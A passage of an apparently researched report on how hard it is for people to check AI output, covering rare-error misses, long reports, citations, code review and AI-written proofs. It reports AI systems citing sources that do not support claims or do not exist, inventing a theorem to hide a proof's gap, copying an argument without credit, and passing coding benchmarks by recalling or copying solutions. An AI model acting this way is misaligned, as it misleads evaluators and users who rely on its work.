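The proportion of wrong outputs can change how people search for errors, as well as how researchers score their performance. In an experiment published in 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport screeners look for weapons in luggage. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

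People who search pictures for targets and rarely find any tend to give up sooner on each picture. They also want stronger evidence before they report a target, because they have learned that most suspicious shapes are harmless. Long sessions also make people miss more, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they began to miss more of them within the first half hour.

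If the same thing happens with AI output, evaluators will catch a smaller share of errors as systems improve, though the total number they miss can still fall. At the miss rates from Wolfe's experiment, an evaluator checking 10,000 outputs would miss 350 errors if half of the outputs were wrong and 30 if 1% were. But a developer who measured the evaluator's catch rate by planting flaws in half of the answers would expect 93% and get 70% in real use if only 1% of outputs were wrong. A fairer test would plant flaws about as rarely as they occur, but it would need far more answers and paid hours to observe the same number of misses.

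False alarms also make rare errors harder to handle. Suppose the evaluator wrongly rejects 5% of the good outputs. If 1% of the 10,000 outputs are wrong, the evaluator correctly rejects 70 of those 100 but also rejects 495 good outputs, so about seven in eight rejections are mistaken. An evaluator who is told this after every batch has good reason to reject fewer outputs, and would then miss more of the real errors.

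It is uncertain how well these results carry over to AI output. Looking for a tool in a picture takes seconds, while an expert may spend hours on a report and can look up doubtful claims. A direct test would give evaluators the same AI errors at different frequencies, which neither Kim and colleagues nor the *GDPval* team did. Rarity also can't explain everything that experts miss. Scientists rejected only slightly more of the AI systems' criticisms than of the human reviewers' (14% versus about 10%), yet they were far more likely to agree on which AI criticisms were wrong than on which human ones were. In FrontierMath, errors affected two problems in five, and the mathematicians who vetted the problems still missed those errors.

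## Judging long documents

An expert who catches most errors in a short answer may do much worse with a long report, because judging it means reading the report and its sources, checking each claim against those sources, noticing what is missing, and weighing all of this to reach a verdict.

Checking the citations takes most of the time needed to evaluate a long report. According to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026), reports by Asta, an AI tool that reviews research literature, typically contained 74 to 78 citations. Five of these reports ran from 1,500 to about 3,100 words, and Asta generated each in under three minutes. A person can read 2,500 words in about ten minutes. If it takes five minutes to open a source, find the relevant passage and compare it with the report, checking 75 citations would take another six and a quarter hours. An evaluator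 with one hour could read the report and check ten of the citations.

Evaluators who are short of time can skip the sources without anyone noticing, because the label looks the same whether or not they checked. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 97 researchers. Of those who review papers for journals and conferences, 76.7% do not thoroughly check the references. Evaluators also overlook some claims, which then go unchecked. *FactReview* (2026) describes a study in which master's and PhD students with reviewing experience listed the claims in 36 papers. On average, each student found 68.3% of the claims in an inventory that combined the students' lists with an AI system's. An unaided review of one paper took 95.6 minutes.

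Omissions are the hardest flaws to see because nothing in the text marks them. A reader who suspects that a date is false can look it up, but to notice a missing fact, an evaluator has to know it already or find it in the sources. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, describe an expert comparing two answers about why people go bald on top of the head. One answer mentioned only hormones, while the other mentioned hormones and environmental factors, so any careful reader could see which covered more. The expert added that both had left out genetics, a third major cause, which a non-expert could have missed even after a long comparison of the two answers.

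Omissions are also hard to count, because someone first has to decide what a complete answer would contain. The formula given earlier for long outputs counts only wrong steps, not omissions.

### Summarising a whole book

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. A person needed over 12 hours to read a book and more than another hour to summarise it. The project collected about 100,000 labels and example summaries. In the same amount of human time, it could have collected summaries of at most 2,000 books.

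So the team split the task. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly a page each, and the model summarised every passage. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group, which left about 20 summaries for the whole book. Further rounds reduced these to one.

Evaluators could now judge a summary without reading the book. A passage took about two and a half minutes to read, and comparing two summaries of it took another minute and a half. Comparing several summaries of the same passage cut the average to 1.8 minutes per comparison, including the reading.

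In later rounds, evaluators compared each summary with the shorter summaries the model had worked from, without consulting the book. A summary that repeated a mistake from one of those shorter summaries could therefore still get a high score. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let evaluators check the original text, but this would have made the evaluators' task harder and complicated the software. The model could also take in only about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time.

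The final test still required people who had read the books. The team chose 40 popular books from 2020 and had two people read each one, write a summary, and rate the model's summaries from one to seven. At 12 hours per book, the 80 readings alone would have taken 960 hours. The two readers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the model's summaries was better.

More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored a six, and more than 15% scored a five. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too, but were much better on average. Summaries of whole books also scored well below summaries of the individual pieces, because errors accumulated from every round of summarizing.

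Splitting the book into passages also lost information that depended on context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. An evaluator who saw the same passage might well have accepted that summary. In a mystery, a passage summary may omit a detail whose importance becomes clear only in the last chapter. A growing resentment between two characters may show only in hints too minor for a chapter summary to include.

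Omissions are hard to spot. In one published example, the model's best-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* starts with his election in 2008 and covers his health care law, an oil spill and the killing of Osama bin Laden. It leaves out his childhood, his marriage and his time in the Senate, all of which the best human summary includes. Someone who hadn't read the book would find nothing obviously wrong with the model's version.

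Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need to split it into parts, but a person checking the summary still needs 12 hours to read the book.

### Rating small pieces, or only some of them

Evaluators can also split up the text they are judging. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers, averaging a little over 200 words each. Evaluators rated faithfulness, which is whether the source states or clearly implies what the summary claims. Some gave each summary one overall score. Others marked each clause as supported or unsupported, and the score was the share of supported clauses. Three people rated each summary under each method.

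The table gives the standard deviation among evaluators' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale. A lower number means closer agreement.

| Summaries | One overall score | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with limits on copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Part of this improvement comes from averaging many yes-or-no judgements, which evens out individual slips. Closer agreement therefore doesn't prove that the evaluators made fewer mistakes. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order, but clause-by-clause rating gave more precise estimates and showed where the errors were.

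In a related experiment with planted errors, evaluators took about 41 seconds per clause. The first five clauses of a summary took them nearly two minutes each because they didn't yet know the story. Software that highlighted relevant sentences in the source sped up those first clauses but saved no time overall, and accuracy was 92 to 93% with or without it. Almost all evaluators who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the entire source anyway.

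To reduce the work, Krishna and colleagues tried having evaluators judge only a random half of the clauses in each summary. The ranking of summaries was close to the one based on all the clauses, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 (1 means an identical order), but the standard deviation among evaluators rose by 30 to 40%. Evaluators still have to read a source of several thousand words, so judging half the clauses saves less than half of the total time. When they judged 30% of the clauses or fewer, evaluators of the biomedical summaries agreed with each other less than evaluators who gave one overall score.

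Krishna and colleagues warn that partial rating may work badly when errors are rare. Suppose an evaluator checks a random 20 of a report's 100 claims and recognises every error among them.

| Wrong claims in the report | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 15 | 97% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 1 | 20% |

A developer can still estimate a system's average error rate by sampling claims from many reports. But finding no errors in the sample is only weak evidence that a particular report has none, and someone relying on that report may care more about its errors than about the average.

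Clause-by-clause rating doesn't measure completeness. A one-sentence summary of a novel gets 100 if the sentence is true. Every clause also has equal weight, so a wrong dose counts the same as a wrong page number. Training a model on such scores alone would reward it for writing only what is safe and easy to support.

### Experts comparing long answers

One overall judgement can account for completeness and importance, but experts differ in how much weight they give each. Xu, Song and colleagues hired people with at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields, such as biology, law and history, to compare pairs of long answers to questions from Reddit and write a paragraph explaining each choice. The experts reported spending 15 to 30 minutes per question and received $3.25 for each, or $6.50 to $13 an hour, far below the rates recruiters now advertise for experts.

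Agreement among the experts, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. No field had more than three experts, so these figures are rough. When one answer came from GPT-3 and the other from a highly rated Reddit comment, the experts chose GPT-3's 61.8% of the time on average. They chose it 90% of the time in economics and law but only 24.4% in history, which had the longest and most complex questions.

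To see what experts pay attention to, the researchers compared 50 expert explanations with 50 that crowd workers had written for WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowd workers 20 times. Completeness decided the choice 12 times for experts and six times for crowd workers, who relied more on conciseness and specific details. The two groups judged different questions, and the experts' explanations were about three times as long, which gave them room to mention more factors. Still, the difference fits the baldness example, where noticing the gap required knowledge of the subject.

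Xu, Song and colleagues attribute the experts' disagreements to different priorities rather than mistakes. They recommend separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and completeness, which would at least show what the experts disagree about.

### What published evaluations leave out

Papers that claim a model writes good long texts often report little about how people judged the texts. The analysis of 284 papers that Tallam cites is *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, by Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026). They started with 9,172 papers from major conferences on language technology between 2023 and 2025. They used language models to help identify 1,891 that studied long text generation and used human evaluation. They then read a sample of 356 of these from 2024 and 2025 and kept the 284 that met both conditions.

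| Information about the human evaluation | Papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Qualities judged, such as accuracy or coherence | 98% |
| Number of texts judged | 85% |
| Number of evaluators | 77% |
| Instructions to evaluators | about 50% |
| Agreement between evaluators | 46% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Statistical measures, such as confidence intervals | 9% |

The median paper reported 7 of the 20 items on Mei and colleagues' list, and none reported all 20. Some items don't apply to every study, but the team would expect most papers to report 15 or 16. They counted an item as reported if the paper gave any information about it. In a trial with five papers, their coders' agreement on yes-or-no questions had a kappa of 0.51, so the percentages are approximate.

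If a team doesn't publish how well its evaluators agreed, even if the team measured it, readers can't tell whether a reported preference for a new model would hold up with other evaluators. Suppose people preferred the new model's text in 60% of 170 comparisons, which is the median number of texts judged. The 95% margin of error from chance alone would be about seven percentage points either way, and it doesn't account for whether the evaluators knew the subject. Details of the evaluators' pay and time would help readers work out whether anyone could have checked the sources. Without those details, "people rated our reports as accurate" may mean only that the reports looked accurate.

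Reporting may have improved somewhat. In an earlier survey, Krishna and colleagues found that of 44 papers that used human evaluation of long summaries, only 12 (27%) reported agreement between raters. But based on Mei and colleagues' counts, the share of papers on long text generation that used human evaluation fell from 66% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. Half of the 284 papers used language models as judges. Researchers increasingly check those judges against human ratings, so errors in the ratings can affect the automatic scores too.

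### When a citation doesn't support the sentence

Several AI companies now sell "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a benchmark of 100 research tasks, found that reports by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro contained an average of 111 citations that supported their claims, along with others that did not. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the share of citations on this benchmark that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's system to 94% for Claude with web search. In a later test, *MemoNoveltyAgent* (2026) compared claims with the full text of the cited papers and measured a share of 87.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5 version.

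These figures imply that between 6% and 22% of citations don't support the sentence they're attached to. A report with 75 citations would have roughly 5 to 17 bad ones. In AI-written investment reports, *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that readers couldn't verify 10 to 20% of claims from the citations. One report, citing the official case page, stated that Britain's competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The page gives the date as 3 November, so anyone who opened the link could have caught the error.

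In the same test, a report gave the correct price for a company takeover but cited a web page that, as far as a web archive could show, had never existed. An evaluator would catch this error only by checking the citation as well as the claim.

How long a check takes depends on what the evaluator is checking. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes how two professionals audited 20 research runs with the relevant web pages in front of them. Each run contained about 155 actions by the AI system and 286 claims. At 10 to 20 seconds per action or claim, one person needed 25 to 50 hours to check all 20 runs. The two professionals' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.83 (Cohen's kappa).

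Finding out whether a source exists can take much longer. Xu, Qiu and colleagues ran software over 2.2 million citations in published papers. It cleared the easy cases and flagged 2,530 citations that it couldn't match to a real work. Sixteen people spent about a month checking these by hand and found 739 invalid. That is about an hour per citation if all 16 worked full time, and less if they didn't.

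A source can support a sentence that is still false, because the source may be outdated, disputed or chosen selectively. Many claims also have no citation. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, reports that no current benchmark checks every step from the claim to its citation, the cited passage and the source's reliability.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested in *DeepFact* how well experts judge a claim against the wider literature, which can take hours per claim. They recruited PhD-level specialists and had AI systems write reports on questions from areas where each specialist had published. Each specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident about and judged 40 claims in each. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing such tests.

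The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four in five claims contained a planted error, so rejecting every claim would have scored 80%, if any rejection of a false claim counted as correct. On the same assumption, the specialists caught between 51% of the planted errors (if they accepted every true claim) and 76% (if they rejected every true claim). Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds in which AI systems challenged the existing verdicts with evidence and the specialists decided whether each challenge was right.

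## Reviewing computer code

Reviewers can test a program by running it, which they can't do with a research report. Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which shows the lines they want to add, remove or alter. Automated tests run on the new version, then one or more colleagues read the change, comment on particular lines and ask for corrections. The author revises the change until the reviewers approve or reject it. If they approve it, somebody *merges* it into the program.

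A reviewer has to check that a code change does its job and harms nothing else, and judge whether other programmers will be able to maintain it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) separates a change's correctness from its *reviewability*, which depends on whether it comes with a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence that it works and a person who can answer for it. A correct change that touches forty files without explanation is still hard to review.

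### What tests catch

A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests are good at catching crashes, wrong results on ordinary inputs, and damage to older features that have their own tests. They can't catch a fault that appears only on inputs nobody thought to try.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes a real example from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Django checked new usernames against a pattern that was supposed to allow only letters, digits and the characters _ . @ + and -. A simplified version looks like this:

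```python
import re

def is_valid_username(name):
    return re.match(r'^[\w.@+-]+$', name) is not None
```

| Username | Should the function accept it? | Does it? |
|---|---|---|
| maria | Yes | Yes |
| maria.k@home | Yes | Yes |
| maria k | No | No |
| maria! | No | No |
| (empty) | No | No |
| maria, followed by a line break | No | Yes |

The first five rows would make a reasonable set of tests, and the function passes them all. It fails the sixth because a dollar sign at the end of a Python pattern matches just before a final line break as well as at the end of the text. A site could therefore end up with two accounts whose names look identical on screen. Django's programmers fixed the bug by replacing the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the end of the text. A reviewer could spot the bug in seconds by knowing this quirk, but could otherwise read the line ten times and still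 approve it.

Other faults don't change the program's output, at least at first. If an author writes a new function to format dates without noticing that the program already has one, both copies work, but somebody may later correct an error in one and not the other. Poor design can also give the right results today but make every later change slower. Security holes do produce wrong behaviour, but usually only on inputs that an attacker has searched for. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 19,450 comments that reviewers left on 3,177 changes by AI agents. The reviewers often raised documentation, code style, testing and security as well as correctness.

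### More changes than people can read

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their number of merged changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, by which time AI had written about 90% of the changes.

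| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If the share of changes with no human review rose from 11% to 32% as the total grew 3.1-fold, the number of changes with no human review rose about ninefold.

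The quality figures nevertheless hardly changed. The share of changes that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share that were *reverts*, changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly.

A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality here, because the people who decided what to merge were reading less of the code. Reverts happen after merging, so they are more informative. If reviewers had let through a lot of code that broke the product straight away, reverts should have risen, so He and colleagues reasonably take the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. Nobody would revert the username check until somebody abused it, and a duplicated function might never lead to a revert.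 Even if the rate of faults stayed constant, there would be about three times as many in total.

The number of bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old errors or new ones that AI had introduced. But in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The researchers cannot rule out harm to quality, because their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

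The company shared its data but took no part in the analysis. The record of who used AI comes partly from the logs of two commercial coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code. Such vendor logs count accepted lines and money spent, so they measure how much people used a tool but not how good its code was. Vendors' interests also affect much of the public debate. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, warn that the blog posts and forum threads they analysed include advocacy by companies with products to sell.

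Evidence from public code is mixed on how often people review AI-assisted changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined projects from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, AI-assisted changes received 36% as many reviewer comments per thousand lines as changes had in early 2024, and other changes received 46% as many. Longer changes would lower these figures even if reviewers wrote as many comments on each change. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes people wrote with AI were closed without any explicit review.

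Agarwal and colleagues found that human review of AI agents' code became more common. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged changes in their sample had no human review, but by early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. For 40.1% of the agents' changes, however, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agents' changes therefore get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

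### How reviewers describe the work

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. The paper doesn't name the company, but three of its four authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and the fourth did the research as an intern there. Reviewers reported in the survey how often they ran into various problems, and whether this happened more or less often than before their colleagues began writing code with AI.

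| Problem | Reviewers who meet it at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code broke conventions of style or architecture | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
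| The code duplicated an existing function | 27% | 39% | 26% |
| The author could not explain the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Reviewers report that subtle errors seem to have increased, while breaches of convention, which are fairly easy to see, are about as common as before. The increase in duplicated functions is less statistically certain. These findings rely on people's recollections, and only 9% of those who received the survey gave usable answers, perhaps disproportionately those with complaints.

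One developer described an AI system's change to an email product that fixed the reported problem but introduced a subtle fault. The fault would have affected how people view their mail about 99% of the time, and the team noticed it only after merging the change. Interviewees said that such changes often pass their tests and solve the local problem, so only someone who knows the rest of the product can see the harm.

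Reviewers also used to look less closely at the work of colleagues who usually wrote good code, but AI has made that shortcut less reliable. One interviewee said he now has to check every change as if an intern had written it, because he can't tell how much of it his colleague wrote or even read. Others described colleagues who passed review comments straight to an AI system and sent back whatever it produced, which left the reviewer to guide the system in fixing its mistakes.

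Reviewing was more mentally draining than before for 56% of respondents, while 24% disagreed. Some welcomed how reviewing had changed, since AI tools can remove small mistakes and free people to think about design, and 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards design questions. But tests provide the least information about design and purpose. Reviewers who used AI to help them did not report less difficulty keeping up.

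### Would a maintainer accept code that passes the tests?

Researchers usually measure coding ability by running tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with the judgement of people who read the code.

For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the tests that the projects' own programmers had written 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of its changes and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, and these had the following faults:

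- All four lacked adequate tests of their own.
- Three had missing or substandard documentation.
- Three had problems with formatting or similar conventions.
- Two had other problems of quality, such as code that was hard to read or maintain.
- One did not do its main job correctly, although the tests had passed it.

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an agent's code change that had passed the tests. That is about a third of the 1.3 hours the original programmers had spent on each task on average, so the agent saved work but did not finish it. These were rough estimates by METR's staff, who do not maintain the projects.

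The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), had project maintainers review AI-written code. It drew on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects. In each task, a model gets the code and a description of a problem, and hidden tests check whether its change solves the problem without breaking other features. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes for 95 tasks without knowing who or what had written them. The changes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

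The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these, so some rejections reflect differences in taste or standards between maintainers. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this correction, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests.

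Maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons: the change did not properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. The balance of these reasons shifted as models improved. Maintainers accepted only slightly more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of Opus 4's rejected changes failed only on quality. That is progress for someone who wants a working program, though the acceptance rate barely reflects it.

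The study was harsh on the models in giving each a single attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after comments. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. But the study was lenient in telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a flaw in every change that passed the tests in the earlier study. Newer models may do better than any of the five. The projects in both studies have high standards because hundreds of people contribute to them, and a script that will run only once does not need to meet those standards.

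### When the tests are wrong

Maintainers rejected many changes that had passed the tests, but good changes can also fail them. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, although three experts had vetted every task before the benchmark came out.

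In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task requires a tool that draws diagrams of code to show the types of values. The tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that names the function differently fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single mathematical bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

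OpenAI chose tasks for this audit that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among those that OpenAI didn't audit. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the share at 5 to 10%. METR had maintainers read changes that failed the tests on 27 tasks and found that the tests had rejected a valid change on only one. These results are compatible if weaker models fail mostly because their code is wrong. As models improve, faulty tasks make up a larger share of the failures, as with Humanity's Last Exam. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so faulty tests may have caused much of the remaining 19.1%.

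Some models still passed faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning on one, it referred to the release notes for the Django version that contained the fix. Gemini 3 Flash recited the description and fix for the username task when given only the task's number. The problems and solutions are public, and the models had evidently seen some of them in training, so a pass on such a task may reflect memory rather than skill.

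OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. An independent audit, described in the forum discussion *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. The audit's figure may be lower partly because OpenAI also counted tasks with weak tests, which let incomplete work pass. Weak tests were the fault the engineers named most often in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

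The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have passed those by satisfying a weak test, guessing an unstated requirement or already knowing the solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

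### How far it helps that code runs

Code is still among the easier kinds of output to supervise. Two reviewers who disagree about whether a function accepts a line break can run it and find out in seconds, which nobody can do with a claim about the causes of a war. Tests also save reviewers a lot of reading. Suppose an AI system submits 100 changes and 60 pass the tests. If maintainers would accept about half of those, as METR's results suggest, the tests have removed 40 changes that were nearly all bad and raised the share worth accepting from about 30% to 50%. A person still has to identify the 30 or so changes to reject among the remaining 60, without further help from the tests.

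The benchmarks also come with tests from programmers who had already solved the problem and knew what a solution should do. In everyday work, a team that asks an AI system for a new feature has no such tests until somebody writes them. If the same system writes both the feature and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both, and the tests will pass. Training a model on people's approval doesn't necessarily help. In a programming experiment, Wen and colleagues found that such training made a model's wrong programs harder for evaluators to catch.

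A missed fault matters more when nobody can undo the harm it causes. If a change misplaces a button, a team can revert it within minutes of the first complaint, and may sensibly merge such changes after a glance. Reverting a change that exposed customers' passwords prevents further exposure but doesn't recover the passwords that somebody has already copied.

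## Checking research mathematics

A mathematical proof covers every case of its theorem, whereas passing a set of tests shows only that a program works on the inputs somebody tried. A proof either establishes its theorem or doesn't, and experts who disagree about it can go through it line by line until they find the gap or agree that there isn't one.

Even with this clear standard, checking a proof can be slow. The Kepler conjecture concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres, and Tom Hales's proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify the proof as a whole after years of review. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check it.

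### Thirty referees for 39 proofs

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own research. In February 2026, the organisers released ten problems they had solved but not published, and let anyone work on them for a week. They soon found that some of the AI solutions were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", Harvard FAS reports. They also couldn't always tell how much of the work an AI system had done alone. OpenAI acknowledged in *first proof submissions* that for some problems it had presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by people.

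The second batch was much stricter. For *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians contributed ten unpublished problems, each with a known proof of at most eight pages. The organisers ran four AI systems without human help and gave each 24 hours. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt per problem. The other three were *harnesses* (programs that call publicly available models) from academic teams. One harness returned nothing on one problem after repeated errors from OpenAI's servers, which left 39 solutions.

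Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days. The editors replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each solution to two or three referees, who chose one of four verdicts. "Minor revisions" meant a few easily corrected errors, "major revisions" meant a flaw that would take significant work to repair, and "reject" meant the approach was not clearly salvageable. The editors then settled on one verdict per solution.

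| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | $9,116 |

The first two verdicts counted as a pass, and seven of the ten problems received at least one pass. On a problem about randomly disturbed equations, the human authors' proof had taken them four to five weeks. ProofCouncil found a different proof, which all three referees rated essentially flawless. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. Momus's results may understate what it can do, because timeouts corrupted parts of its run.

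Referees often asked for minor revisions because of missing credit rather than faulty mathematics. The editors had told them not to rate a correct and comprehensible proof below minor revisions, however badly it was written or cited. One problem was a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had recently proved. Three systems solved it by adapting his published argument, and two of them never cited it. One of those two copied parts of it almost line by line, including the labels on his diagrams. All three received minor revisions, although the editors thought a journal would probably have rejected the near-copy if a person had submitted it.

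Checking these proofs took people far longer than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took to write them. Thirty people working for two days provide 60 working days, or about 12 hours per solution if they spent all of that time grading. The olympiad solutions in *Hard2Verify* took about two and a half hours each to check. At $125 an hour, a typical rate for Mercor's experts, 12 hours would cost $1,500, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote each solution for about $12 in roughly 40 minutes. The referees could also compare the AI solutions with known proofs, which nobody can do for an open problem.

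### Careful on the easy steps, vague on the hard ones

Referees often found that an AI solution explained the routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest one. One solution even justified the step (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. Another covered easy material at length, then dealt with the crucial step in a vague paragraph that appealed to "standard arguments" and cited important books unrelated to the claim.

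ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the metric geometry problem relied on a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem. The invented theorem was essentially the statement the system had to prove, so the rest of the proof followed trivially.

Other errors were harder to see. On the problem about randomly disturbed equations, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a real result but misstated it as holding everywhere. The result holds only *almost everywhere*, meaning that the exceptions have total size zero. For example, almost every number between 0 and 1 is irrational, but one half is not. The proof needed the result at every point, so the misstatement hid the central difficulty. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

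An evaluator who checks only a small random sample of a proof's steps will probably miss a single gap. If the gap is in the hardest step, they may also be impressed by how carefully the system justified the other steps. An expert can go straight to the hardest step, but only if they know which one it is.

The editors' summaries describe few outright disagreements between referees, mostly about how much repair a proof needed. One referee asked for minor revisions to the wording of a solution that the other found essentially flawless. The longest debate was over a ProofCouncil solution that presented a key claim as a known fact. The referees established that the claim was not in the literature, thought it was probably true, and spent a lot of time on ways to prove it. They could not agree whether the gap called for major revisions or rejection, and the editors chose rejection. On another problem,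 one referee rated ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution between major revisions and rejection.

Experts seem to agree more easily on whether a proof has a gap than on how serious the gap is. The evidence is limited because the referees worked in the same place and could ask one another mathematical questions, although the organisers told them to reach their own verdicts.

### Losing points for a wrong proof

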